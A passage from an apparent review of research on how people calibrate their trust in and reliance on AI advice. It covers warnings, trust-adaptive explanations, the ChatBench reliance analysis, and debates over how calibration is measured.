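Peters and Scharlau also tested whether a warning helps. They told some participants that the AI could make obvious mistakes, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it. These participants switched to wrong advice 34 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent without the warning, and both groups switched to right advice 74 per cent of the time. A more detailed analysis suggested that the warning slightly reduced the benefit of right advice without reliably reducing the harm from wrong advice. People can't tell from a general warning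 which recommendation to doubt, so we would expect it, at most, to make them more reluctant to follow any advice.

### Adapting the support to the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tried a more targeted remedy. In their experiments, the AI changed how it presented its advice according to the trust rating the participant gave after the previous problem. When trust was below 5 out of 10, it added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added a reason why the answer might be wrong, such as another condition that could cause the same symptoms. A language model wrote these additions in advance.

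The researchers tested the two kinds of text separately and compared the results with those of participants who saw only the AI's answer and confidence:

| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error it was meant to reduce | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% |
| Sum of the two error rates | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
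| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

These ranges cover the three settings and include only problems on which trust was low or high and the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. The fall in the summed error rate suggests that participants became better at telling right advice from wrong. When the researchers used both kinds of text in the same session, the benefits added together.

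Showing the texts on every problem worked less well. Always showing supporting explanations made the doctors' diagnoses less accurate, and in one setting it led people with low trust to reject correct advice more often. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these participants had seen so many misleading explanations that they stopped believing them.

Extra time may explain part of the benefit, because participants who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision. In another experiment on the science questions, a ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance among people with high trust, even though it gave them no new information. Showing people with low trust a message that the AI was "thinking" for ten seconds before the advice did not help, but that delay gave them no extra time to consider the recommendation.

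Each group had only 20 to 30 people, so a few distrustful participants could account for many of the low-trust problems. Srinivasan and Thomason also report that the approach worked with a real language model as the adviser. However, it depends on knowing how much the user trusts the AI at each moment. They tried to infer this from participants' behaviour but could not do so accurately enough, so a working system would have to keep asking users.

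### When the remedy is more reliance

Most of these remedies aim to make people more careful, but people may do better by following an AI more often when it is much more accurate than they are. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from ChatBench, an earlier study in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a confidence rating, then consulted either GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Both models are now old, but the difference between them is still useful for comparison.

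The AI raised workers' accuracy from 61 to 82 per cent across the two groups. But workers with GPT-4o were right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for GPT-4o alone. When GPT-4o disagreed with their first answer, they followed its advice in about 70 per cent of cases.

Kong and colleagues compared the workers with a simulated rule that selected whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and how often GPT-4o answered that question correctly. The rule selected GPT-4o's answer in about 92 per cent of disagreements. Its accuracy was 87.7 per cent, 2.6 percentage points higher than the workers'.

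We can see why by asking who is right when a user and an AI disagree. If their errors are independent, we would expect these results per 100 questions:

| | Science questions with the simulated AI | ChatBench with Llama-3.1-8b | ChatBench with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| User right when working alone | 67 | 61 | 61 |
| AI right | 71 | 79 | 88 |
| Only the AI is right | 23 | 31 | 34 |
| Only the user is right | 19 | 13 | 7 |

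The first column shows Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment with the better of their simulated assistants. In that experiment, a disagreement was little evidence of who was right, so participants had to judge each case. When only one of GPT-4o and the worker was right, it was GPT-4o about five times as often. The worker should therefore have followed GPT-4o's answer unless there was good evidence that the particular answer was wrong.

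If the workers had relied on GPT-4o more, they would also have followed more of its wrong answers. Their over-reliance rate would have risen even though their accuracy improved, so a low over-reliance rate is not a good goal in itself. A worker who accepted GPT-4o's answer only when it was right could have done better still, reaching about 95 per cent accuracy.

With the weaker model, the simulated rule did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues explain that the rule used only two numbers, while the workers could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning. If they are right, the workers did some useful process-based evaluation, which mattered more when the adviser made more mistakes.

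Kong and colleagues relate these results to earlier work by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, who divided the losses from poor reliance into reliance loss, which comes from following an adviser too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong cases. More trust could correct the reliance loss of workers with GPT-4o, but it would not have helped those with the weaker model, who already did about as well as the model alone.

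Kong and colleagues also show mathematically that low trust can sometimes protect people. In their model, users treat an AI's opinion as independent when it rests largely on evidence they already have, so they count that evidence twice. Suppose a doctor is right 76 per cent of the time and a weaker AI 67 per cent, and the doctor already knows nine-tenths of what the AI's advice is based on. If the doctor gives the advice the full weight of an independent opinion, they will be right only 75 per cent of the time. Giving it about a third of that weight removes the loss.

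This was not a serious problem in ChatBench, where Kong and colleagues estimated that workers already had about 7 per cent of GPT-4o's evidence and 13 per cent of the weaker model's. The workers erred mainly by giving the AI only slightly more than a quarter of the weight it deserved. The data don't show how this error developed, because Kong and colleagues inferred trust from the workers' final answers and did not track how it changed from question to question.

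### What the measures can establish

Researchers disagree about whether many of these studies measure calibration. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) point out that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, yet researchers often measure both by counting how often people agree with an AI and follow its advice.

The falling-quality experiment shows how misleading such a count can be. Participants gave the AI's answer on 45 per cent of the images it got wrong, although they would have made some of those mistakes without any advice. Their reliance would still look almost perfectly calibrated from the overall figures alone, because they gave the same answer as the AI on 77 per cent of all images and the AI was right on 80 per cent.

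Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated doesn't show whether it is. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 people in South Korea about an AI system they each used. People who trusted their system more were more likely to say that their trust matched its performance (standardised coefficient 0.63), and those who said so relied on it more (0.60). But people who thought they trusted a system too much would presumably start trusting it less, so most people will consider their own trust about right. Someone who greatly overestimates a system could give the same answers as someone who judges it accurately. Rehman acknowledges that self-assessed calibration may differ from actual calibration, which the survey did not measure.

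Srinivasan and Thomason's findings hold up well against these objections. The researchers asked about trust separately, before the decision it was supposed to predict, and scored each decision against a known answer. Biswas and colleagues also measured beliefs and choices separately, and their probability estimates allow the most direct test of calibration. The speed-dating experiments show that feedback changed how far people moved towards the AI's predictions, but they are weaker evidence about trust. The weight of advice alone can't show whether anyone over-relied, because it is the same whether the advice was right or wrong. The improvement that Kong and colleagues calculated is a gain in accuracy, so it doesn't depend on whether the weight they call trust reflects what workers believed about the AI.

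Benk and Sokol have a more basic objection, which applies even to the best of these studies. Calibration requires a known right answer, and many decisions don't have one. In their example, a hiker in fog asks an AI which of two paths to take, and it correctly recommends the shorter one. That path has no shelter, and when a storm arrives the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. A researcher who scored only the recommendation would record this as appropriate reliance, because the AI was right about the distance. But the hiker may have needed to ask about shelter, or to wait for the fog to clear.
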